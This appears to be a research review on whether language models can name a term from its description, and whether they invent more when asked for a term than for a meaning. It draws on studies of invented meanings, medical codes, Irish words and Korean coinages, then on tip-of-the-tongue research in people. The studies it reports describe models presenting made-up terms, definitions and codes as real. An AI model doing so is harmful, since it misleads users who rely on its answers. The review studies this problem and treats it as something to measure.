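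### Choosing a name without a link back to it

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model could also pass the multiple-choice test with a connection in one direction. If the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, it can check whether Bobby Paterson was a founder of each band. This requires only the connection from band to bassist, which is the order in which the Wikipedia text gives them.

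Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) report very similar reasoning by a model in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on imaginary celebrities, again with some of the names always coming before the descriptions, and then rewarded it for answering correctly after thinking. In one test it had to name a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model considered Cassidy Hammond, recalled that Hammond was an architect, and moved on to Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer. It rejected many people this way before it reached the diver.

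The method only works if the right name comes up as a candidate and the model then recalls its description correctly. Without thinking, a model got no better at the task even with 16 attempts. Thinking clearly helped, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and well below what the model achieved with the training facts in its prompt. If a user asks for the word for the tip of a shoelace, the candidates might be "eyelet", "grommet" and "ferrule". Unless they also include "aglet", checking them can at best show that none of them fits.

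Coda-Forno and colleagues found further signs that models store the two directions separately. They compared a model's internal activity when it completed a fact forwards and backwards, and the two patterns were far apart even in models that had learned to do both. For Gemma-3 4B, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts, though a more complicated connection could still exist.

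WikiProfile therefore gives good evidence that the fact is in the model, but weaker evidence that the model has a usable link from the description back to the name. If the link exists, more thinking may be enough for the model to produce the name. If it doesn't, developers may also need to train the model on text that requires it to name things from their descriptions.

Thinking nearly closed the gap for GPT-5 but helped much less with the imaginary celebrities, perhaps because they had appeared in the training data only with the name first. Facts from Wikipedia often appear elsewhere with the description first. Most ordinary words are probably closer to the Wikipedia facts in this respect.

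### When the name is a code

The clearest case in which naming is easier comes from biomedical databases, which give each concept a standard identifier. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, asked models for the identifier that belongs to a term and for the term that belongs to an identifier. The first task resembles a reverse query, since the user knows the concept and wants its label. The second is like asking what a label means. GPT-4o scored as follows:

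| Database | Term to identifier | Identifier to term |
|---|---|---|
| Protein names and gene symbols | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| Gene Ontology (parts of the cell) | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Human Phenotype Ontology (signs of disease) | 8.8% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o was better at finding the label in all three, as were the two smaller models in the study. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to word order, since biomedical texts usually give the term before its identifier, as in "ataxia (HP:0001251)". Exact matching may account for some of the difference, because a protein's full name can be written in more ways than a short symbol can. Even so, these results contradict any general rule that models are worse at finding names.

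The two ontologies use arbitrary codes, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. A gene symbol, by contrast, usually resembles the name of its protein. TP53 stands for tumor protein p53 and FGF for fibroblast growth factor, so a model that knows the field's naming conventions can use the protein's name as a clue to the symbol.

Pericharla and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs from each database, with a separate version for each direction. For Gene Ontology terms, the training corrected 77.0% of the answers on those 200 pairs but only 0.7% on other terms, so the model had memorized those codes. For gene symbols, it corrected 7.0% of the answers for unseen proteins and 13.9% in the other direction. It also turned 4.6% and 6.0% of the answers from right to wrong, leaving net gains of only 2.4 and 7.9 points. Gene symbols also appear far more often in the biomedical literature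 than the codes, so their resemblance to protein names may not be the only reason for the difference.

The same contrast exists in ordinary language. A model that has rarely seen "nephritis" could work out its definition from "nephr-", for kidney, and "-itis", for inflammation. The parts help less in going from the definition to the word, because medical English also uses "ren-" for the kidney, as in "renal", and only convention makes "nephritis" the right term. A model that relies on parts alone could easily produce a word that nobody uses, as one did with "actorive".

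"Aglet" has no parts that would help an English speaker, so a model has to remember both the word and its meaning. A definition can be roughly right, but a name has to be almost exactly right. "The hard bit on the end of a lace" adequately explains what an aglet is, as would dozens of other wordings, whereas a model that misremembers "aglet" as "anglet" gives the user a different word or something that isn't a word. An arbitrary name is therefore hard to reconstruct from a faint memory, even when that memory is enough for an adequate definition.

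### Ordinary vocabulary in both directions

Senel and Schütze (2021), in *Does He Wink or Does He Nod?*, used WordNet to test models on dictionary words. The models had to pick either the word that fit a given definition from a set of closely related words, or the definition that fit a given word from the definitions of that set. The sets had about 50 members on average. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 OpenAI model, picked the right definition for 47.3% of nouns but the right noun for only 29.8% of definitions. For verbs, the figures were 48.6% and 32.8%.

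Here the model chose among given answers, the format in which the WikiProfile gap disappeared. Senel and Schütze suggest that definitions are easier to tell apart because they contain more information than single words. The scoring method may also explain the difference. In both tests, the model computed the probability of a word after a definition, and it never had to write a definition itself. To choose a definition, the program compared the probabilities of the same word after different definitions. To choose a word, it compared the probabilities of different words after the same definition, which gives common words an advantage. "Wink" might score higher than "beckon" because it is more common, even where "beckon" fits the definition better. When choosing words with GPT-2, the program also compared only the first token of each.

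Two English speakers who tried 20 sets in each direction scored 62.5% when choosing definitions and 57.5% when choosing words. The difference is two answers out of 40, too small to show that people find either direction harder.

*Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4's definitions with dictionary ones and manually checked the 50 words for which GPT-4 and Merriam-Webster seemed furthest apart. GPT-4 had attempted 48 of them, and 47 of its definitions were similar to the dictionary's. The exception was "Acton", which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person. Even on these words, where GPT-4 seemed likely to do worst, it did much better than the average of about 59% that Bui and colleagues found when models had to supply the word. But the two studies used different models and words, and the scoring was more lenient for GPT-4's definitions, because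 a person judged whether they were similar enough.

Cárdenas Piepereit studied recall failures with everyday nouns in three small models, singling out objects that a model couldn't name even though it chose the right description when given the name. After a description, the internal activity of all three models carried information about the object's name, and copying that activity into another prompt made the name more probable. The effect was weak when the copy covered only one position in the text. Comparisons between objects that the models named and objects that they failed to name gave mixed results, so it remains unclear whether the models could have retrieved the missing names.

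Ordinary words also have an advantage over imaginary celebrities, because each is connected to many other words. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on isolated facts about celebrities and found almost no reversal. When they instead used a network of facts about animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, the model did better than chance on reversed facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may find "eagles are a type of bird" easier if it has also learned that eagles have wings. A word like "giraffe" has hundreds of such connections, while "aglet" has few. The disadvantage in finding words is therefore probably smaller than the celebrity experiments suggest, at least for common words.

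### Lower accuracy and made-up answers

A model that finds fewer names doesn't necessarily make up more of them. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 forward queries and 74 of 100 reverse queries correctly. Of the other 17 forward queries, it answers "I don't know" to 2 and gives a wrong meaning for 15. Of the other 26 reverse queries, it answers "I don't know" to 20 and gives a wrong name for 6. The model then fabricates less on reverse queries, even though its accuracy on them is lower.

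None of the experiments on reversed facts provides these numbers. Berglund and colleagues told GPT-4 to say "I don't know" when an answer was unknown, but their 33% success rate counts such replies and wrong names alike as failures. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of names from a fixed list, so their model could neither abstain nor invent a name. The model consistently gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. When a user describes a meaning and asks for the word, that tendency would lead to misapplied terms more often than invented ones.

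WikiProfile is even less informative about abstention. The prompts asked for a short answer and nothing else. Calderon and colleagues scored each question by dividing the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out replies that were partly correct, made no attempt or couldn't be assessed by the grader. A model that is right once and says "I don't know" seven times therefore scores 100% on the question. They excluded under 5% of replies, but that may be because the prompts asked for only an answer.

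The rule can also leave out a relevant answer. One WikiProfile question is what the wall around a church in Ollur, India, is called. The right answer is "Elephant Wall", and Gemma 3 4B answered "Perimeter Wall". The grader treated this as neither correct nor incorrect, because the wall does run around the perimeter. But "Perimeter Wall" isn't the wall's name, and someone who didn't know the real name could easily believe it was.

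## Do models invent more when they are asked for a term?

Nobody yet knows whether models fabricate more when users ask for a term. No published study appears to have asked a model both to name terms from their meanings and to explain the same terms, and then counted the made-up answers. Pericharla and colleagues tested both directions on the same biomedical terms, but they recorded only whether each answer was right. Hosseini and colleagues counted Persian expressions that models had made up, but they never asked for meanings.

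*PhantomBench* provides good evidence on forward queries, which give a term and ask for its meaning. The closest evidence on reverse queries, which give a meaning and ask for the term, comes from studies of medical coding, translation and the coining of new words. Models made up answers in most of these studies, sometimes in large numbers, but the tasks are so different that comparing the rates would reveal little about whether models invent more when asked for a term than when asked for a meaning.

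### Meanings for terms that don't exist

To build PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen made new terms from parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". They made up names of events, places and creative works in a similar way. One made-up conference, for example, was called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and threw out the 28% that appeared there. After they removed some repetitive names, 36,901 terms and 25,510 names remained.

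The prompts asked whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any answer that treats a non-existent term as real is a fabrication, so nobody has to check its details. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer by whether the model had abstained. On a sample of 120 answers, it agreed with human judges at least as well as the judges agreed with one another.

Six fairly small open models answered questions about all 62,411 items. They fabricated in 33.4% of answers about meaning and 16.2% of answers about existence. Over all four kinds of question, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's rate was low partly because it tended to abstain in general, including fairly often on terms that do exist.

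Asking what a term means takes for granted that it means something. Google's commercial models answered questions about a subset of 1,060 terms, and for them this assumption made a much bigger difference:

| Model | Fabricated when asked if the term exists | Fabricated when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
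| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the four, gave the most false meanings. Larger models didn't reliably invent fewer meanings either. Llama 3.3 70B made up a meaning for 50.9% of the terms, nearly twice the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. PhantomBench doesn't cover any closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may behave differently.

"What is the word for this?" similarly assumes that a word exists. If wording has a similar effect on reverse queries, asking "Is there a word for this?" instead should produce fewer invented terms. PhantomBench can't confirm this because every question in it supplies the term.

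Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained, probably because the search found nothing. Web search may help less when users describe a meaning and ask for the term. A search for "entermolecule chemistry" can return no results, but a description in ordinary words will nearly always match some page.

### Real but rare terms

People are more likely to ask about a rare term than a non-existent one. *PhantomBench* therefore compares non-existent items with real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones that appear at least 500 times. Across eight models, four kinds of question and both types of item, abstention rates on non-existent items had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare items, but only 0.31 with those on common ones. (A correlation of 1 means the two rates rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.)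 Jung and Gonen conclude that non-existent terms can stand in for rare ones in tests.

That conclusion holds for abstention but not necessarily for fabrication. Any definition of a non-existent term such as "entermolecule chemistry" is false, but a definition of a rare disease may well be correct. A model that made up meanings for 40% of non-existent terms could therefore do so for a much smaller share of rare terms, even if it abstained equally often on both.

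A reply that abstains can still give the user false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that abstained and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 replies contained something false.

### Invented medical codes

SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary of clinical concepts, each with a numerical code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to assign SNOMED CT codes to the clinical phrases in hospital discharge summaries. This resembles a reverse query because the model starts from a concept and has to supply its code, which can be checked against the official list.

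The researchers varied how much help the models got. In two conditions the models had to find the phrases themselves, and in one of those they also had to give each phrase's position by counting characters. In a third condition they received the exact phrases, and in the last they chose from codes that a search had retrieved. The table gives the share of distinct codes that don't exist:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
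|---|---|---|---|
| Find phrases, count characters, give codes | 19.5% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Find phrases, give codes | 28.3% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| Give codes for the exact phrases supplied | 38.2% | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Find phrases, choose from retrieved codes | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

These percentages count each code once, however often a model used it. If repeats are counted, invented codes made up between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes the models gave without retrieval. This share is lower because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones.

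Born and colleagues conclude that supplying the exact phrases made the problem worse. The problem was worse for all three models than when they had to find the phrases and code them. Compared with the character-counting task, it was worse for GPT-5.2 but slightly better for the two Claude models.

The instructions may explain the increase. When the researchers supplied the phrases, the prompt required a code for every one and gave the model no way to decline. A model that found its own phrases could leave out any that it couldn't code, and the character-counting prompt also let it enter a row of zeros if it was unsure. The results therefore don't show whether models invent more because the request is more precise or because they have to give an answer.

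Many of the invented codes were for concepts that do have a code, which is like making up a name for the tip of a shoelace when the word "aglet" exists. For each model, Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases for which it invented the most codes. In the two conditions where models found their own phrases and worked without retrieval, 50% to 81% of these phrases had a real code in the test data. Many were abbreviations from blood tests, such as "MCV" and "RDW".

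Real codes with the wrong meaning were even more common than invented ones. For the supplied phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code 45% of the time, an invented code 14% of the time, and a real code that didn't match the test data 41% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 30%, 14% and 56%. Some of the mismatched codes were close enough to the expected concept that a clinician might accept them.

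An invented SNOMED code is also easier to catch than an invented English word, which has no built-in check. Every code ends in a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits. In most conditions, this digit was wrong in over 99% of the invented codes.

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was in hospital notes and how often models invented a code for it. In an earlier study, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 terms for signs of disease, and it got 8% right. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.33 with how often the code appeared in biomedical articles, but only 0.03 with how often the term did. The two results are compatible if errors depend on how often a model has seen the label, not on how familiar the concept is. For example, a model might have trouble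 finding the word for the tip of a shoelace, which everyone knows, because few people ever write "aglet". However, Do and colleagues measured only accuracy, so GPT-4's wrong answers may include both real and invented codes.

### What retrieval fixed and what it cost

In the retrieval condition, the model first listed the clinical phrases without coding them. A program then turned each phrase into a vector and found the five SNOMED concepts whose names had the most similar vectors. The model picked one of the five or answered with zeros if none was suitable. GPT-5.2 invented no codes under this procedure, and each Claude model invented one.

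By the usual measures, though, the models were much less accurate with retrieval. When Claude Opus 4.6 found phrases and coded them from memory, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 68% and its recall (the share of the expected answers it found) was 55%. With retrieval, its precision fell to 20% and its recall to 25%. Both measures also fell for the other two models.

However, Born and colleagues report two other scores that went up. One measures how much the text a model labelled with each concept overlaps with the text labelled with that concept in the test data. For Opus, this score rose from 9.0% to 14.6%, and a version that gives partial credit for related concepts rose from 27.3% to 45.4%. So retrieval seems to have produced many codes that were close to the expected ones but didn't match them.

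Some of the loss probably comes from this particular search. The researchers fixed the number of candidates at five and didn't try to optimise retrieval. If the right concept wasn't among the five, the model couldn't choose it. A bare abbreviation like "RDW" also contains very little information for a similarity search to match.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they used that system to re-annotate the test data. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. It also makes the other models' accuracy harder to interpret, because an answer could be counted as wrong just for differing from Emtelligent's choice. The counts of invented codes aren't affected, because they depend only on the official list.

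### Words that look right

Translation also requires a model to find a word for a given meaning. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4 Mini translate two technology articles and a science talk into Irish. They found 21 nouns and verbs that don't exist in Irish in GPT-4's translations and 52 in Mini's, or 0.86 and 2.14 per 1,000 tokens.

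These rates are much lower than those from PhantomBench, but most of the text consisted of ordinary words. The share of difficult words for which the models made something up would be a fairer figure, but the study doesn't report it. Castilho and colleagues chose technical texts because general news had produced no invented words in a pilot. They also told the models to translate everything except names, and asked again if any English words remained, so the models weren't allowed to keep a difficult English word as a human translator could.

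Many of the inventions followed the rules of Irish. For "windmill", Mini produced "gaothmhoill", which joins *gaoth* (wind) to *moill* (delay) and correctly softens the first consonant of the second part, but would mean something like "wind-delay". GPT-4 translated "microcontroller" as "micririaltóir", which combines a prefix for "micro" with a word for a person who controls something. Castilho and colleagues called this a good attempt because they knew of no official Irish term. They put only three of the 73 inventions in that category.

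GPT-4 invented fewer words than Mini, but a larger share of its inventions followed the rules of Irish grammar and word formation (71%, compared with 40%). These results suggest that a better model's mistakes may be rarer but harder to notice, though the numbers are small and the study covers only two models.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested whether models could define recent Korean words and coin new ones. They collected 4,271 words, many of which compress longer phrases. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable from each of three words. The researchers first asked 21 models to define the words. When a model failed to define a word, they gave it the word's building blocks and a description of the concept, and asked it to make a new word.

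GPT-5.6 sol produced exactly the word Korean speakers use in 60.6% of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 44.6%. The eight open models averaged 11.1%. The description contributed little, since GPT-5.6 sol scored 63.1% with the building blocks alone. Knowing the word helped much more. With the description, GPT-5.6 sol scored 81.2% on the words it could define.

None of these answers is a fabrication, even when it differs from the established word, because the prompt asked for a coinage. The test also gave the models the right word parts, which a reverse query doesn't. In a small control with 25 concepts, Kim and colleagues supplied only a description, and the models used the same method of word formation as Korean speakers about 44% of the time, compared with 82% when they had the parts. A model that works from a description alone will therefore often build a well-formed word that isn't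 the one people use.

An invented term can be convincing because readers judge an unfamiliar word by its spelling, its parts and how well those parts fit the meaning, and a model that is good at forming words gets all of these right. Readers can't tell from the word itself whether anyone else uses it.

Asking a model to explain a term it invented may not reveal that the term is fake. In *PhantomBench*, models were somewhat more likely to make up a meaning for a term that looked plausible. Jung and Gonen measured a term's plausibility by the probability a language model assigned to it, how smoothly its words followed one another, and how closely it resembled the real term it was based on. The correlations were weak, at around 0.2, but they held for all three measures in all seven models. Asking whether an unfamiliar word exists could work better, since that question drew far fewer fabrications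 from the Gemini models than asking what a term means. PhantomBench didn't test words that the model itself had just supplied, and models might treat those as real more often.

### Frequency and confidence

None of these studies had the models report how confident they were, so they provide very little evidence on whether models are more confident in the terms they fabricate than in the meanings they fabricate.

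PhantomBench comes closest to measuring confidence. Its judge classed a reply as an abstention if the reply expressed enough doubt, even if it also included a guess at the meaning based on the parts of the term. The 33.4% therefore covers only fabrications without an adequate warning, and might be higher if hedged guesses were included. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between mildly confident false definitions and emphatic ones.

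In the studies closer to reverse queries, the prompts left models hardly any room to express doubt. Born and colleagues required codes in a fixed format. Castilho and colleagues told the models to return only the translation, with no comments, so "gaothmhoill" came without a warning. A chatbot answering an ordinary user can add "I'm not certain this is a real word", but these experiments can't show how often it would.

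KoAGE did tell models in its forward task to write "don't know" instead of guessing at a definition. But Kim and colleagues scored "don't know" as wrong, so their accuracy figures don't distinguish those answers from made-up meanings.

### A matched test

A fair comparison would cross the direction of the query with whether an established term exists. That gives four groups of questions:

| | A term exists | No term exists |
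|---|---|---|
| Forward query | What does "aglet" mean? | What does "sonnower" mean? |
| Reverse query | What is the word for the tip of a shoelace? | What is the word for a parent whose child has died? |

Here "sonnower" stands for a word the researchers would coin for the bereaved parent and check against a large body of text. Both questions in each column are then about the same concept. Terms from PhantomBench, such as "entermolecule chemistry", wouldn't work in the right-hand column because they have no meaning for a reverse query to describe.

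The researchers would need a clear rule for what counts as a missing word. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a strict one, under which a concept counts as a lexical gap even if a phrase can express it. This avoids arguments over which phrases are established, but the prompts would then have to ask for a single word. Less famous gaps would also make better test items than the missing word for a bereaved parent, which so many people have written about that a model could have memorised the right reply.

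Choosing the made-up words is harder. Models will reject words that look odd, which will make forward queries seem safer than they would with natural-looking words. One solution is to have models openly coin words for the concepts and then use those words in the forward queries. The words would then resemble those that models are likely to invent in reverse queries.

The prompts should make equal assumptions in both directions and give the same permission to answer "I don't know" or "there is no such word". PhantomBench found that asking about meaning instead of existence can change the fabrication rate severalfold, which could easily hide the effect of direction. A second set of prompts could ask "Does this word exist?" and "Is there a word for this?" to measure the effect of wording separately.

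The coders who classify the answers shouldn't know whether the model was asked for a definition or a word. The form of each answer would reveal this, so an assistant could first rewrite them all as a term paired with a meaning, such as "aglet: the tip of a shoelace". The coders would then decide whether people use the term with that meaning. Other coders could record separately whether the original reply hedged, abstained or labelled its word as new.

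A program could do a first check for invented words. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) treats a word as non-existent if it is missing from a list of 2.6 million distinct words, most of them Ukrainian. Like matching film titles to Wikipedia articles, this method can reject real words and accept real terms that don't fit the description. The coders would still have to search for the flagged words and compare the meanings of the rest with the descriptions.

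To measure confidence, researchers could ask the model for the probability that the term is established with the given meaning, using the same wording in both directions. They would then compare the average stated probability for fabricated answers between the two directions and check calibration in each. Asking for a probability might itself make the model more careful, so half of the queries should leave that request out.

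### How many questions it would take

Suppose that models fabricate in 30% of forward answers and 40% of reverse answers. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one where there is none. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of items needed in each is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)²

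The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The value 0.35 is the average of the two rates. The numerator is (1.322 + 0.565)², or about 3.56. Dividing by 0.01 gives about 356 items per group, or 1,424 for all four groups.

The items have to be independent. Asking about 36 concepts ten times each would give 360 answers but far less information than asking about 360 concepts once each, because a model tends to answer the same question in similar ways.

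Using the same concepts in both directions can reduce the number needed. A test for paired data, such as McNemar's, uses only the concepts for which the model fabricated in one direction but not the other. Suppose a model fabricates in both directions for 20% of the concepts, only in reverse for another 20%, and only forwards for 10%. The rates are still 40% in reverse and 30% forwards, but about 234 concepts would now be enough. If fabrications in the two directions were unrelated, the test would need about 359 concepts, each asked both ways.

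These numbers apply to one model. Fabrication rates differed widely among the six main models in PhantomBench. Asking for a term might increase fabrication in some models and reduce it in others, which an average could hide, so each model would need its own result.

### Scoring answers when several words fit

Near-synonyms could bias the comparison even with enough items. The coders can accept any wording of a definition, but the answer key for a reverse query may list only "talkative" when "loquacious" fits as well. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke allow for this by defining the task as returning a word or a set of suitable words. A test that accepts only one word will count good answers as misapplied terms and overstate the errors on reverse queries.

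The choice of answer key can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose 30 out of 100 reverse answers differ from the expected word, and 20 of those are good synonyms. A key that accepts only the expected word gives an error rate of 30%, while one that also accepts good synonyms gives 10%. This 20-point gap is twice the 10-point difference the test is meant to detect.

Some near-synonyms are wrong, so the coders can't accept them all. In one KoAGE task, models chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, and one option was a near-synonym that didn't suit the context. That option accounted for 48% of the commercial models' wrong choices. Scoring by similarity of meaning would also reward some wrong answers. For example, "orphan" would get partial credit as the word for a bereaved parent because both involve a death in the family, even though an orphan is a child whose parents have died.

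A better method is to have several people list the acceptable words for each description before they see any answers. Coders could then class each new answer as acceptable, wrong or disputed. Forward answers would need the disputed class too. Kim and colleagues had an AI judge rate definitions as exact, partial or wrong, and a person who checked the ratings agreed with 81% of them. Researchers could report the fabrication rate with and without the disputed answers. If reverse queries have the higher rate in both cases, near-synonyms are unlikely to be the reason.

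## What happens when people try to name something from a definition?

Most of the tests of language models recorded only whether the model gave the right name. Psychologists who ask people the same kind of question also let them report a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, in which they can't produce a word but feel sure they know it and expect it to come back at any moment. Alan Brown concluded in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991) that people have this experience about once a week, more often as they get older, and find the word during it about half the time. Many people who ask a chatbot for a word are presumably in this state, like the film forum users whose posts went into the TREC track.

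### Definitions of rare words

Roger Brown and David McNeill ran the first experiment on tip-of-the-tongue states, reported in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They read definitions of 49 rare words, including "sampan", "apse" and "nepotism", to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Students who knew the word, or had no idea, waited. Those in a tip-of-the-tongue state guessed its first letter and number of syllables. They also listed any words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. Then the experimenter read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

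The students reported 360 of these states. The researchers could check the guesses in 233 of them, because the student recognised the word or had already come up with it or a different one. In these cases, 57% of the guesses about the number of syllables were right. Brown and McNeill also report 57% for first letters, but the separate counts in their paper add up to 117 out of 233, or 50%. As a rough baseline, only 8% of the words that students listed as similar in meaning began with the right letter.

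Students trying to recall "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, listed similar-sounding words that included "Saipan", "sarong", "sanching" and "sympoon". The last two aren't real words. The students weren't fabricating, because they offered "sympoon" only as something that resembled the word they wanted, but a chatbot that gave it as the name of the boat would be.

Brown and McNeill asked for these details only from students in the state, so they couldn't tell whether people outside it would have guessed just as well. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) asked both groups. Cleary and Schwartz (2025) report in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* that people in the state did recall more about the word, but this may be because they guessed more often. Suppose people in the state make 50 guesses over 100 questions and get 5 right, while people outside it make 10 guesses and get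 1 right. The first group gives correct details for 5% of the questions and the second for 1%, but both groups are right in 10% of their guesses.

In *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience*, Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) asked students 80 general-knowledge questions. According to Scientific American, students in a tip-of-the-tongue state were five times as likely as other students to volunteer details in one experiment. Their guesses about sounds and syllables were no more accurate, and they got about 11% of first letters right, compared with 8% for the other students.

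These numbers are far below the ones from 1966. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since Brown and McNeill left out the 127 states in which the student rejected the word and never found another. Their best evidence is the 36 cases in which students recalled the intended word before anyone read it out. In 20 of these, the student had already guessed the first letter correctly. Nobody had prompted these students, so they can't have mistaken an unfamiliar word for the intended one. But people who remember more of a word are also more likely to find it. Students who only recognised the word on hearing it got 42% of the first letters right.

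### From a meaning to a sound

In the most widely accepted account of how people produce words, a speaker first goes from the concept to a *lemma*, a mental entry that holds the word's grammar but not its sound, and then from the lemma to the speech sounds (Oliver and Humphreys, 2019, *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*). In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the first stage has succeeded and the second has failed or stopped partway. Someone looking for "sampan" has found the entry for the boat but can't retrieve all of the word's sounds. This would explain why hearing the first sound or syllable often ends the state. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (Xie and Wang, 2026) attributes this effect to activation that flows back from sounds to words.

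Brown and McNeill compared searching for a word to looking through a card index. One of their definitions, for the word "sextant", described a navigational instrument for measuring angular distances. A person who hears it pulls out the cards for navigational instruments and compares the definition on each card with the one they heard. If the card for "sextant" is complete, they name it. If the card has the right definition but only "s", a gap and "t" for the word, they are in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

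If that card doesn't turn up, the result depends on the other cards. A person who knows precisely what "compass" means will see that it doesn't match and say they don't know the word, but a person with only a vague idea of what a compass does may accept it and confidently misapply the term. So saying "I don't know" at the right moment requires good knowledge of the words that don't fit. The same is probably true of a model that checks candidates one by one, as Gemini did when it searched for the free-diver among imaginary celebrities.

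People often settle on the wrong word. Oliver and Humphreys showed 40 students definitions of 70 rare words and had them press a button for "Know", "Don't Know" or "TOT" (tip of the tongue). After each response, the students saw the answer and said whether it was the word they had been thinking of. In the first session, they had been thinking of a different word in 26% of the "Know" responses and 48% of the "TOT" responses. Some of those words may also have fitted the definition, so these percentages are upper limits on the errors. Even so, the difference between people and models can't simply be that people admit they are stuck while models make something up.

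### A weak link or a competing word

According to the *transmission deficit hypothesis*, which Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991, the second stage fails because the link from the word's meaning to its sounds is too weak. These links weaken when a person rarely uses a word and as the person ages. Under the *blocking hypothesis*, the cause is instead another word, usually a similar one, that comes to mind first and gets in the way.

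The two explanations make opposite predictions about the effect of reading a word that shares some sounds with the target. If the link is weak, reading the word should strengthen those sounds and make the state rarer. If another word is blocking the target, reading a similar-sounding word should make the state more common.

Jones and Langford found that people had more tip-of-the-tongue states after seeing a word that sounded like the target than after seeing one that was similar in meaning or unrelated. People read a definition before seeing the second word, so someone searching for "alchemy" might then see "axial". Critics objected that people might have finished searching for the target before the second word appeared. When later researchers presented the similar-sounding words before the question, the states became rarer. In *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue*,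 Ouyang, Cai and Zhang (2020) also showed people names before pictures, and similar-sounding names reduced the states more in older adults than in younger ones. They controlled for how well people could suppress distractions, so poorer suppression of competing words is unlikely to explain the age difference.

Other evidence for blocking comes from a diary study in which people reported words that sounded very much like the target in 70% of their tip-of-the-tongue states. However, such words may come up because people keep searching when they are stuck. Cleary and Schwartz cite a 2006 study by Kornell and Metcalfe, which found that the competing words are an effect of the state and not its cause.

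Brain scans haven't settled the matter. Gong, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, analysed scans of 576 people aged 18 to 87 who had tried to name 50 famous faces. They calculated each person's rate by dividing tip-of-the-tongue states by the total of those states and correct names. People with more efficient connections among the brain regions that process word sounds had higher rates. Gong and colleagues take this as support for blocking, reasoning that a richer network contains more competitors. But the scans measured nerve fibres, not competing words, and two measures for individual regions showed the opposite pattern. Xie and Wang's review links frequent states to *less* efficient networks. It also describes newer accounts in which weak links and poor suppression of competitors both contribute,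 and these seem to fit the mixed results best.

When someone asks a chatbot for a word and gets a wrong one that sounds similar, the mistake might help them find the right word if the problem is a weak link, but it could keep them stuck for longer if competing words are blocking the target.

### Wrong words that come back

Psychologists call the other words that keep coming to mind *interlopers*. Oliver and Humphreys also use the term for fragments, such as a first letter. They tested whether the same interlopers would return by giving their 40 students the same definitions again a week later. Whenever students were stuck or didn't know a word, they had 15 seconds to say aloud whatever came to mind.

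The students had seen every answer in the first session, yet 27% of their tip-of-the-tongue states came back for the same word. The state returned for 41% of the words that students had failed to find on their own, but for only 15% of those they had found. Oliver and Humphreys argue that people learn the error, because each failed search strengthens a path to the wrong sounds. Students who found the word had also come across it twice, in their own search and on the screen, which could explain part of the difference.

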